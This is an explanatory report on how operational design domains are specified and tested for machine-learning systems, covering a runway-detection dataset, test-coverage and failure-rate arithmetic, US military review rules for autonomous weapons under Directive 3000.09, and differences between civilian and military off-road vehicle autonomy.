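In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work on a system that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft's nose camera. Six parameters define their system domain, which is more exact than the drone team's because a landing follows a standard geometry.

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
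| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw (nose left or right) | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8° to 0° |
| Roll (wings tilted) | −10° to 10° |

The team knows the camera's position and focal length, so it can calculate where the runway's corners will fall in the picture for any combination of these values. Other image-level properties need human judgement, so experts sorted visual features by how much the detector should depend on them. The runway's four-sided shape and main markings are primary, a control tower is secondary, and the colour of the surrounding vegetation should make no difference. If later analysis shows that a model relies on the vegetation, the developers know they have a bias to remove.

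The dataset must then cover the domain (completeness), match the specified distributions (representativeness), have accurate labels, and come from sources that suit the purpose. Labelling enough real footage by hand would have cost too much, so the team generated most of the pictures with Google Earth Studio, which can render a view from any point on an approach.

Google Earth Studio could not simulate bad weather or realistic night scenes, so the team restricted the landing system's domain to clear daylight. They had already restricted it to fully visible runways with standard threshold stripes, and to one candidate runway at a time, because a plain object detector cannot determine which of two parallel runways the pilot wants. A later version that also uses Microsoft Flight Simulator made the weather restriction unnecessary. The available data thus determined part of the domain, though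 in principle it should be the other way round. This is legitimate as long as the people who decide when the aircraft may use the system know about the limit.

The team checked coverage by comparing distributions rather than calculating a single score. Aircraft positions filled the whole approach cone, and most runways took up between 20% and 80% of the box drawn around them. Very large boxes were scarce, which means there were few pictures from just before touchdown. Runways also clustered around the middle of the picture. Clustering was a defect for the drone team, but here much of it follows from the limits on pitch, and data should be evenly spread only when conditions in use are.

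Cappi and colleagues compare the training set with the test set, which they assume represents the domain faithfully. The comparison would not reveal a gap that both sets share, such as a type of runway that neither contains. Most of the evidence also depends on whether synthetic pictures are close enough to real ones, which the paper leaves to future work.

### Why tests cannot cover every combination

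Suppose the runway team divided each of its six parameters into five bands. That would give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations for every runway. If they added four more attributes with five values each, perhaps season, haze, sun position and runway surface, the total would be:

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

Testing every combination at one test a minute, day and night, would take more than 18 years. Some combinations are impossible, but even if nine in ten were, almost a million would remain. Each combination also covers an unlimited number of pictures, so passing a test on one picture is weak evidence that the system will pass on the next picture of the same kind.

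Test engineers often settle for a pairwise design, a set of tests in which every value of each attribute appears at least once with every value of each other attribute. Ten attributes form 45 pairs. If each attribute has five values, each pair has 25 combinations of values, or 1,125 in total. A single test covers 45 of these, one for each pair, so at least 25 tests are needed. A practical design needs a few dozen.

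This greatly reduces the number of tests and catches faults that depend on two conditions, as the hospital shuttle's rule about speed on a wet road does, but it can miss faults that depend on three. For example, a runway detector might fail only when the sun is low, the runway is wet and the aircraft is banking. Ten attributes with five values each have 120 × 125 = 15,000 three-way combinations. Each test covers 120 of them, so 50 tests cover at most 6,000, or 40%.

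A pairwise design also suits ordinary software better than a trained model. A program with a faulty rule for two conditions usually fails whenever they occur together, so one test is enough to expose the fault. A neural network might fail on only one in five pictures with a particular pair of conditions, so a single test of that pair would miss the problem four times out of five. Repeating the tests with different pictures makes a miss less likely, but adds back some of the tests that the pairwise design eliminated.

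### Expected failure rate

Covering a combination also leaves open how much it matters, which depends on how often it occurs. The expected failure rate R combines the two:

R = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ

Here pᵢ is the share of use in condition i, and fᵢ is the share of cases in that condition in which the system fails. The conditions must not overlap, and the values of pᵢ must add up to 1. The delivery robot calculation had two conditions, kerbs with leaves and kerbs without. The next example, which also uses invented figures, is a drone detector used in three conditions.

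| Background | Share of intrusions | Share missed | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sky | 70% | 2% | 1.4% |
| Buildings | 25% | 8% | 2.0% |
| Trees at dusk | 5% | 40% | 2.0% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **5.4%** |

Only one intrusion in twenty happens against trees at dusk, but these intrusions contribute as much to the total as those against buildings. If the owner moves the detector to a wooded site, where the shares are 50%, 20% and 30%, R rises to 14.6%. A tester who ran equal numbers of trials against each background would measure 16.7%, which is not the failure rate at either site. The share of failures in a pairwise design therefore does not estimate the failure rate in use. Equal numbers of trials are still useful for measuring each fᵢ, and the tester can then weight the results by each site's shares.

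The calculated failure rate leaves out failures that occur under conditions missing from the list, although these add to the real rate. When an opponent picks the conditions, the share of each one depends on the opponent's choices rather than on the site.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Testers sometimes run a long series of trials without a single failure. This doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, but it does set an upper limit. If the true rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

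(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the statisticians' rule of three, a tester who runs 300 trials and sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, and even that rate may be too high for a system that people's lives depend on.

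The rule assumes that the tester draws the trials from the conditions of use, in the proportions in which those conditions occur. Three hundred clean trials against open sky would not support a claim about performance against trees at dusk. Even a properly drawn sample provides little evidence about rare conditions. If trees at dusk made up 2% of use, about six of the 300 trials would take place in that condition, and six clean trials would show only that the failure rate there is below about 39%.

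The trials must also be independent, which is easy to get wrong with image data. Belcaid and colleagues point out that several pictures of one drone intrusion count as one intrusion. A ten-second clip at 30 frames a second contains 300 pictures, but for the rule of three it is much closer to one trial than to 300. Cappi and colleagues raise the same concern about generating thousands of pictures of each runway. The system must stay the same throughout the trials, so if the developer retrains the model after trial 200, the count starts again.

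### A target-recognition trial that went wrong

A US Air Force trial shows what can happen when test conditions differ from the training data. Major General Daniel Simpson, then responsible for intelligence and surveillance on the Air Force staff, described it publicly in December 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes him at length, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) relayed the story.

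The experimental program was meant to detect surface-to-surface missiles. The Air Force first gave it data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle, and it performed well. It then received data from a different sensor, used to find several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although it estimated its accuracy at 90%. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

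The viewing angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed, and without tests that vary one factor at a time, nobody can say how much of the drop each caused. A pairwise design would at least have mixed old and new values of the three attributes. Simpson's account is good evidence that the failure happened, but his figures are too rough to show its size reliably. He gave no number of trials and no exact accuracy for the first sensor, and he didn't explain how the program's confidence was calculated.

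The confidence figure is the more troubling of the two because an operator who acted only on detections with a score above 80% might still have acted on a typical wrong answer. Kaakai and colleagues would call the near-vertical pictures outliers for the model. Recognising them requires a check that does not rely on the model's own score, and out-of-distribution detection is an attempt to build one.

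More data would help, but armed forces struggle to get it, as Defense One explains. A car company can photograph pedestrians from every side, but pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles are scarce, and most are taken from whichever viewpoint was useful at the time. That viewpoint is often overhead, the angle from which Simpson's program failed, so even common views don't help if developers leave them out of the training set. Researchers increasingly fill such gaps with synthetic images. The runway team also did this, though it at least had real landing footage to compare them with.

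## What military rules require of a system's operating limits

A written domain for the missile detector that General Simpson described would have named its sensor and viewing angle, and so would have excluded the near-vertical pictures. Armed forces set limits like these, but they seldom call them an operational design domain, and they divide them among several documents and people.

The main American document is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as DoD Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The directive covers only weapons, excluding mines and cyber tools, so the limits for an unarmed self-driving supply truck come from other rules.

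### The domain under other names

The directive contains the parts of an operational design domain for a weapon but does not combine them into a single description. Most of these parts have a rough equivalent in the standards for road vehicles.

| Wording in the directive | Nearest idea for road vehicles |
|---|---|
| Intended operational environments | Scenery and weather |
| Intended target sets | Objects the vehicle must recognise |
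| Intended mission sets | The planned deployment, or target operational domain |
| Timeframe and geographic area | Limits on time of day and place |
| Expected adversarial countermeasures | None |

ISO 34503 does include interference, but from tall buildings and dense foliage rather than from an enemy.

One of the department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, comes closer to the civilian idea. An AI capability must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and testers must check its safety and effectiveness within them. But a use is vaguer than a set of conditions. For example, "detecting surface-to-surface missiles" sounds like a well-defined use, but Simpson's program failed while doing it.

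The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Those intended conditions are effectively an operational design domain. SAE International's definition of a domain does not cover performance outside it, but the memorandum directs agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to be robust there too. This robustness will be hard to test because nobody has a list of all the conditions outside a domain.

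The summary of the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) refers to "environmental and mission conditions and scenarios" rather than an "operational design domain", though the two terms mean much the same thing. The guidebook's acronym list has no entry for "operational design domain".

NATO's approach is similar. Its vehicle mobility standard describes part of a domain without using the term, and the reliability principle in its 2021 AI strategy calls for well-defined use cases in nearly the American wording. A University of Southampton taxonomy instead grades air and land environments from A to E. These grades let planners compare two places quickly, but testers still need measurable conditions for each grade, just as they need a number for "light rain".

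### Confidence against an adaptive opponent

The directive requires testing and training to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against adaptive adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". Such adversaries change tactics after seeing the weapon in action, so this part of the domain can shift even if the weapon and the weather don't change. Testers have to try only the countermeasures, such as decoys and jammers, that an opponent could plausibly field. Choosing them depends on a prediction of what is plausible, which may be wrong.

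The weapon must also complete its attack within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended, and within any other relevant limits. If it can't, it must end the engagement or request input from the operator. The time limit matters because a target's surroundings change. For example, a military vehicle alone in a field at 14:00 may be next to a bus at 14:40.

The Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), used firmer language about testing than the 2023 version. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, has pointed out that "ensure" became "provide sufficient confidence" in the newer text. The change made the requirement achievable, because no finite series of tests could have met the older standard. By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%.

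The requirement's main weakness is that it sets no numbers for the failure rate or the confidence level. The department does ask for a standard of testing "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement. A missile presumably has to meet a higher standard than a device that only disables a drone's radio, but the reviewers decide how much higher.

The department also defines failure broadly. The causes it lists include human error, lost communications, decoys, jamming (drowning out a radio signal), spoofing (replacing the signal with a false one) and unexpected situations on the battlefield. A missile that homes in on a decoy has therefore failed, even if every part worked as built.

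Under the same definition, minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets". If the developer of the hospital shuttle is unsure how it would handle a gale, the shuttle can stay parked. Holding fire is a less attractive option for a weapon that defends a ship, because that can also get people killed. Restrictive definitions, which exclude everything the developer hasn't mentioned, therefore have greater drawbacks in military use.

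### When a change needs a new review

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

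Their approval covers the weapon as they reviewed it. A modified version needs both reviews again if one of these differs so much that it falls outside what they approved:

- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- the environments it is meant for
- the targets it is meant to attack
- the countermeasures its users expect

A hypothetical drone circles over an area, looks for air-defence radar vehicles and attacks one without further human approval. Reviewers have approved it for use in the desert against two types of vehicle. A version for forests, or one that also attacks supply lorries, would probably need a new review, but a repainted version would not.

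The last item on the list is unusual because the opponent controls it. If the enemy starts setting out inflatable radars with heaters inside, it is unclear whether an unmodified drone already in service would need a new approval. The rule is written for modified versions, and the department's flow chart starts with a weapon that someone proposes to develop or field.

The department clearly requires monitoring. The service that owns the drone must notice when a change in the operational environment calls for more tests, and reviewers must verify before fielding that a monitoring regime is in place. On this reading, the inflatable radars lead first to new tests, and to a new senior review only if the developers respond with a substantially different drone.

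The directive also encourages frequent changes. Testers must confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", which is sensible when the enemy keeps changing its decoys. But each change requires tests to show that critical safety features still work, and a large change requires another senior review. Retraining also restarts the count of clean trials. If the drone's developers retrained its model every week, testers would have to run about 43 trials a day to complete 300 on each version.

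The most important exemption from the senior review covers weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment. This exemption works like a small operational design domain, and a commander who takes the same gun on an offensive patrol is outside it and needs specific approval. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate section on testing.

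Outsiders cannot see how the reviewers interpret "substantially differ". A Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Almost three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as largely unforthcoming on the subject.

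### What testers have to find out

The 2025 guidebook gives government test teams non-binding advice on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers can still change the design. DoD Manual 5000.101 covers the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

The first problem the guidebook identifies is that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective or untestable. For example, "the drone shall operate in contested environments" would be untestable. A tester could work with "the drone shall find at least 80% of radar vehicles from 2 km away, in visibility of 3 km or more, while an opponent jams satellite navigation". This second requirement describes a small part of the operating domain and sets a performance figure for it.

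The quality of the requirements matters more when no human is at the controls. A pilot can notice unusual conditions and turn back, even without written instructions to do so. The guidebook describes safety responsibility shifting from the user to the designer, developer and tester, who have to anticipate those conditions.

The guidebook treats test coverage as a separate challenge and warns that AI components have unknown performance in scenarios nobody has tested. Here too, each added condition multiplies the number of combinations to test, and an opponent can add more conditions. For example, adding four types of decoy, each present or absent, to the hypothetical drone's tests would multiply the number of combinations by 2⁴, or 16.

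In an adversarial test, people play the opponent and search for ways to make the system fail. If they defeat a drone in 20 of 50 attempts, the developers learn which weaknesses a capable enemy is likely to find. Ordinary sampling could miss those weaknesses completely. The 40% rate is not an estimate of how often the drone fails in general, because the testers deliberately chose difficult conditions.

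**Boundary search.** Automated boundary testing, another method in the guidebook, helps determine where a domain's limits should lie. A program generally varies the conditions until it finds the point where performance fails. Suppose the drone finds its targets when visibility is 4,000 m and misses them when it is close to zero. The program tries 2,000 m, then 1,000 m or 3,000 m depending on the result, and keeps halving the gap. After eight tests, it has narrowed the limit to a range of about 16 m (4,000 / 2⁸). Testing at every 16 m would take 250 tests.

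The real search is harder because a detector rarely changes from always right to always wrong at one exact value, so each step needs repeated trials. Thirty trials a step would make 240 in total. The visibility limit may also shift when the sun is low, so the search has to find a line instead of a point, or a surface if there are more attributes. Halving also relies on performance getting steadily worse in one direction. If a detector works at 3,000 m and 1,000 m but fails at 1,500 m, perhaps because of a quirk in its training data, the search could miss the failure.

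Evidence on how closely project teams follow the department's guidance is limited. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Four said their requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

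Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for all 300, and some were at an early stage. The tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not binding rules. The three "don't know" answers are still worrying, because monitoring is how the department is supposed to learn that conditions have changed.

### Who draws the boundary

A car maker declares its vehicle's domain and a regulator checks it. In the US military, the developer, the senior reviewers and the commander each draw part of the boundary. Let D be the conditions that the developer's design and tests support, R the conditions the reviewers approved, and M the limits that the commander sets for one mission. The weapon may then be used only in conditions that belong to all three sets:

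Permitted conditions = D ∩ R ∩ M

This notation doesn't appear in the directive, but it captures how the duties fit together. With invented limits, the radar-hunting drone might look like this:

| Condition | Developer (D) | Reviewers (R) | Commander (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Desert or farmland | Desert | One area of 10 by 10 km |
| Time | Up to 60 minutes in the air | Up to 60 minutes in the air | 14:00 to 14:30 |
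| Targets | Four types of radar vehicle | Two of the four | One of the two |
| Countermeasures | Jamming and two kinds of decoy | The same | Jamming, according to intelligence |

On this mission, the drone may attack one type of vehicle in one area for half an hour. The commander can narrow the limits but cannot widen them, because commanders must use a weapon consistently with its design, testing and approval. If the chosen area is farmland, no condition satisfies all three sets, and the drone should stay on the ground even though its developer designed it for farmland. The commander can set the area and the time but can only estimate what the enemy will do, which is the condition in the last row.

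The commander's share of the work has no close civilian parallel. A dispatcher may lower a shuttle's speed in rain, but the maker has already decided what the shuttle is for. A commander knows things that no developer could know in advance, such as which road refugees are using on a given afternoon. But when the work is divided, each party may assume another has dealt with a problem.

Many of these limits exist only in procedures. Some homing missiles lock on to a target after launch. The department still classifies them as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that maximise the chance that only operator-selected targets are in the seeker's view. Firing the same missile into a crowded area no longer meets the conditions for that classification, even if the missile's software is unchanged.

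Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes another example, the Altius drones from the defence company Anduril. Anduril markets them as able to complete a mission while an operator supervises, but in practice operators reportedly make the final decision on each attack.

The same article shows how a mission limit can become unclear during flight. In its example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive allows semi-autonomous weapons to attack a "specific target group" that an operator has chosen, but it does not settle whether the scattered tanks are still that group. A limit of place or time would be easier to apply, because a drone can check its position and clock against set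 numbers, and no such number identifies a formation that has scattered.

### The order to update the directive

A White House memorandum that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle since 2012. A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had already put the subject in the news.

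No updated version of the directive was publicly known by 2 December 2026, three months after the deadline. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published that day, reported the milestones for a planned drone warfare headquarters, and the directive was not among them.

The Pentagon may have finished the update without releasing it. In April 2026, it approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without disclosing it publicly, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. However, the department cleared the 2023 directive for public release, and that is still the latest version outsiders can check.

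The contents of the update are therefore unknown, but there are a few clues to the direction of policy. The targeting doctrine envisages systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would also extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Planning software would need a different kind of domain, because a program that suggests targets is affected by the age of its intelligence reports rather than by rain.

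For operating limits, the most important part of any new text is the list of changes that trigger a new review. If that list no longer mentioned expected countermeasures, developers could field a modified weapon against a quite different enemy under an old approval.

### The argument over speed

The White House blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI while competitors moved ahead. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, similarly said in Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*, "We were caught flat-footed by the drone warfare in Ukraine and Russia." He put the American stockpile at about 500,000 drones, while Ukraine expects to build at least eight million this year.

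Another argument against slow review is that an opponent can change the conditions in which a weapon operates. If the enemy changes its decoys every two months and approval takes a year, the approved description of those conditions is out of date before troops receive the weapon. A slow review can then create false confidence as well as delay.

Some of the delay may come from a misreading of the 2012 version of the directive, which did not ban autonomous weapons. A former official from the office that rewrote the directive argues in War on the Rocks that many people in the Pentagon believed it did. Clearer wording could correct such a mistake without lowering any standard.

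Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has already applied the case for speed to weapons that shoot down drones. In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system and use case unless a material change creates new risk. Approvers must also issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Hegseth later issued a "corrected copy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so the current terms may differ in detail.

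Counting delay as a risk is reasonable. In a hypothetical case, a base loses four vehicles a month to drones, and an untested defence would halve those losses. Delaying the defence for six more months of testing would mean losing 12 more vehicles. The calculation would change if the tests revealed that the defence sometimes fires at friendly helicopters, but nobody can know beforehand whether they will.

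The rule on repeated reviews is also sound, as long as "use case" includes the enemy's actions. A gun that passed review on a quiet test range is the same system at a base under attack, but the decoys and jamming there would be a material change in its use case. Interim approvals seem the most promising part, because approvers could start with a small domain and widen it as evidence comes in.

The officials building the new drone headquarters want some of that evidence to come from combat. In a letter described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they wrote that the Pentagon will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to buy in quantity. Combat tests a system against an enemy who is really trying, which a test range can't do. But it tests the system only in the conditions of one place and period, and the officials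 themselves point to differences between operations in the Pacific and in Europe.

Critics fear what systems will do in untested conditions. Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how the updated directive would prevent friendly-fire incidents, and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough time to analyze the risks. Gallego (2026) also warned that foreign adversaries might deliberately trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems, because the United States could lose access to bases or airspace after a single bad incident. This objection is stronger than a general plea for caution because an enemy who discovers an untested condition can create it, whereas in civilian use such conditions arise by chance.

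Faster approval also requires staff. The Pentagon division that helps teach project teams the responsible AI guidelines had permission to hire 10 people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026, according to KJZZ, and the GAO considered it unlikely to fill the rest. The department does not discuss individual reviews, so outsiders can't tell how long a senior review takes or how often it catches a dangerous fault, which weakens the arguments on both sides.

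## How civilian and military conditions differ apart from enemy action

Many differences between civilian and military domains have nothing to do with an opponent. A haulage company can choose which roads its trucks use and leave the rest out of the domain, but an army may have to deliver supplies to a place with no road. The table compares common cases. Every row has exceptions. For example, civilian farm vehicles also work without lanes, and a military truck on a home base may drive on excellent roads.

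| Attribute | Common civilian case | Common military case |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain and maps | Paved roads that the developer has mapped | Tracks, fields and forest, often without a usable map |
| Traffic rules and infrastructure | Lanes, signs, signals and shared rules | Few or none away from roads |
| Waiting for better weather | Usually possible, at a cost | Often impossible once a mission has a fixed time |
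| Duration | Hours between depots | Hours to weeks, sometimes far from a workshop |
| Communications | Good coverage on most routes | Weak or absent in remote areas, even without jamming |
| Objects and people | A fairly stable mix | A mix that can change completely between operations |
| Training data | Plentiful for the routes in use | Scarce for the places and objects that matter most |
| Speed of change | Roadworks and seasons | New ground and new equipment within days |

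### Terrain, maps and traffic rules

Road vehicles depend on features that people have built and surveyed, such as lanes, signs and road surfaces. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began its off-road driving programme, RACER, in 2021. Its *Pushing the edge of what's possible for off-road autonomy* (2025) describes the military goal as vehicles that can travel without roads, signs, maps or even satellite positioning.

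Road taxonomies cover the shape and surface of the roadway but leave out rugged terrain, dense forest and mountains, according to *Comprehensive Multi-Environment Operational Design Domain Taxonomy for Intelligent Systems Safety Design* (Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang, 2024).

Grass height and other attributes that a road vehicle can ignore also matter in off-road driving. At one site in *Dynamics Modeling using Visual Terrain Features for High-Speed Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (2024), grass one to two feet tall made it hard to estimate where the ground was. Trees and thick scrub hid other terrain until the vehicle was past it.

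A road lets a driver predict ground that is out of sight. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) gives the example of a driver who doesn't brake at the top of a hill, because roads seldom end abruptly. In open country there could be a ditch on the other side, so RACER's software predicts the hidden ground and becomes more cautious when the prediction is uncertain.

Traffic rules provide the same kind of information about how other people will behave. Designers of a motorway truck can assume that oncoming vehicles will stay on the other carriageway. In a field, vehicles can come from any direction, although there are usually far fewer of them.

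Civilian domains can also include rough ground. Felske and colleagues had to extend the road taxonomy to cover farm machines, and DARPA expects companies to reuse RACER's software in agriculture, construction and mining.

### What off-road trials have measured

RACER's last trials took place in October and November 2025. Army engineers fitted a 12-ton tracked vehicle with a rocket-launched charge that clears a path through a minefield. Soldiers playing the enemy in a live exercise sent smaller vehicles on long-range reconnaissance. According to DARPA, the vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention. However, its account does not include the number of runs, distances or failures, and DARPA also uses it to encourage private investors to back the technology.

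DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) reports that vehicles in the fourth experiment, held at military training areas in Texas in late 2023, completed more than 30 runs on courses of 3 to 10 miles. With nobody on board, they covered over 150 miles at up to 30 mph, and results at night were equivalent. In an earlier experiment, according to Army Technology, vehicles completed more than 55 runs at up to 25 mph.

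The Texas trial was a demanding test because the two teams had no data from the area or practice there, though they could improve their software on site between runs. DARPA reports how many runs were completed but not how many failed. Even if all 30 runs had succeeded, the rule of three would show only that the failure rate on similar courses was probably below about 10% per run.

*Development of off-road autonomy for unmanned ground vehicles* (Thoresen, Baksaas and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from Norwegian tests of a robot vehicle called Tor on routes ranging from open fields to forest. Tor coped with open terrain and wide trails but struggled in dense vegetation and narrow passages, and chance influenced some of its decisions. The team concluded that the vehicle's software was "not yet ready for operational use". These results are more useful for writing an operational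 design domain than a list of successes, because they show roughly where the boundary should be.

Academic trials are much shorter. In *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026), a robot drove 250 to 400 m to each goal. The researchers counted an intervention when the robot was about to enter impassable terrain or had committed to a route it could escape only by doubling back. The second kind of failure does no damage but could delay a supply delivery.

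*TravSUITE* (2026) tested a vehicle on a course about 1.4 km long with snow, tall vegetation and man-made obstacles. The vehicle drove more slowly and needed fewer interventions when it was set to tolerate less risk. A developer can therefore raise a vehicle's speed by accepting more interventions, so DARPA's speeds are hard to interpret without an intervention rate.

### Weather, duration and communications

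A civilian operator can accept frequent weather delays. Aurora runs driverless trucks in the southern United States, and according to its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter*, bad weather constrained its driverless operations in Texas roughly 40% of the time in 2025. The company has since added rain, fog and heavy wind to its domain, and its next software release is due to cover more severe rain.

When the weather is outside an AI driving system's operational design domain, a civilian haulier's freight arrives late. Suppose, by contrast, that a military unit needs fuel every day for five days, and the weather is unsuitable on 40% of days. If the days are independent, the chance that all five deliveries can leave on time is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The commander will want either a wider domain or a human driver. Stopping partway to wait for better weather may also be unsafe in war.

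Extending a system's operational design domain to new conditions requires evidence from those conditions. Aurora (2026) reports 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026, with no collisions that it attributes to its system. By the rule of three, this supports, with 95% confidence, a rate of such collisions below about one in 83,000 miles, provided that the software and conditions stayed the same. But the trucks presumably drove most of those miles in fair weather, so the record provides little evidence about heavy rain.

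The longer a system runs without maintenance, the more likely it is to develop a fault. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Navy's research office, lists mission length and geographic extent as a separate category of risk, because a long or distant mission can invalidate the assessment that planners made before it started. If a sensor has a 0.1% chance of failing in any hour, it has a 0.8% chance of failing on an eight-hour trip and about a 51% chance over 30 days without maintenance. A haulage company can inspect a truck's sensors at every depot, so it may never need to know how the truck performs after a month without cleaning or repair.

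Communications can also be part of the domain. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* treats the connection to a remote operator as one of the domain's components. Satellite positioning and communications are often unreliable off-road, so the one-fifth-scale vehicle described in *AlphaTruck* (2026), which drives at 6 to 10 m/s, does all its computing on board. It can keep moving when the link fails, but a remote operator can't then help it out of a dead end.

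### Training data and the speed of change

Developers usually assume that their training data represents the conditions of use. *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an article by West, Keene and colleagues for the Australian Army's research centre, argues that this assumption rarely holds in defence, where data may be sparse or degraded even before an enemy tampers with it.

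A large dataset may be only a detailed record of a small amount of ground. DARPA (2022) gave the RACER teams over 100 terabytes of sensor data from more than 500 km of terrain, or about 200 gigabytes per kilometre. Aurora's trucks had driven about 800 times as far by January 2026. They repeatedly drove a few routes, which limits the variety of their data, but those are the routes the trucks will work on.

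An uneven dataset can also make an average misleading. In *Dynamics Modeling using Visual Terrain Features for High-Speed Autonomous Off-Road Driving*, coastal dunes supplied only 4% of the data, so a model could do badly on dunes and still have a low average error, like the delivery robot on leaf-covered kerbs. The training and test examples also came from the same driving logs, so the test provides little evidence of how the model would perform outside the four environments in the dataset. RACER's Texas trial avoided this weakness by using ground new to both teams.

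Civilian conditions also change, but usually more slowly or with some notice, as with roadworks. An army can move to another continent within days. West and colleagues ideally want software updates within 24 to 48 hours of a new observation. According to Stuart Young, RACER's programme manager, retraining that used to take weeks can now take a day. That figure doesn't include testing. If testing takes another month, the army has to wait or accept a model with little evidence that it works.

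### The same truck on two roads

In this example, with invented figures, an automated truck works on a mapped motorway, and an army wants to use it on a 180 km supply route in the same region. No enemy is present, but there was fighting in the area a year earlier.

| Attribute | Motorway | Supply route | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Up to 20 tonnes | Up to 20 tonnes | Keeps its range |
| Air temperature | −5 to 40 °C | −5 to 40 °C | Keeps its range |
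| Light | Day and night | Day and night | Keeps its range |
| Surface | Asphalt or concrete | Also gravel, mud and one ford | Widens |
| Steepness | At most 6% | At most 15% | Widens |
| Rainfall | Below 10 mm/h | Whatever falls that day | Widens |
| Visibility | At least 150 m | Down to 15 m in dust | Widens |
| Other road users | Motor vehicles | Also pedestrians, livestock and tanks | Widens |
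| Loss of data link | Up to a minute | Up to two hours | Widens |
| Speed | Up to 100 km/h | Up to 40 km/h | Narrows |
| Friendly checkpoints | None | Guards may fire if the truck fails to identify itself | No civilian counterpart |
| Unexploded ammunition | None | Possible beside the track | Almost no civilian counterpart |

Six of the table's 12 rows have a wider range for the military, and only two have little or no civilian counterpart, so the army could describe the route mostly with civilian attributes and new limits. The developer would still need new data and tests for the wider ranges and for combinations of them.

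The lower speed makes part of the task easier. On level ground, with a friction coefficient of 0.5 and no allowance for reaction time, the truck needs about 79 m to stop from 100 km/h. On a muddy track with a coefficient of 0.3, it needs about 21 m to stop from 40 km/h.

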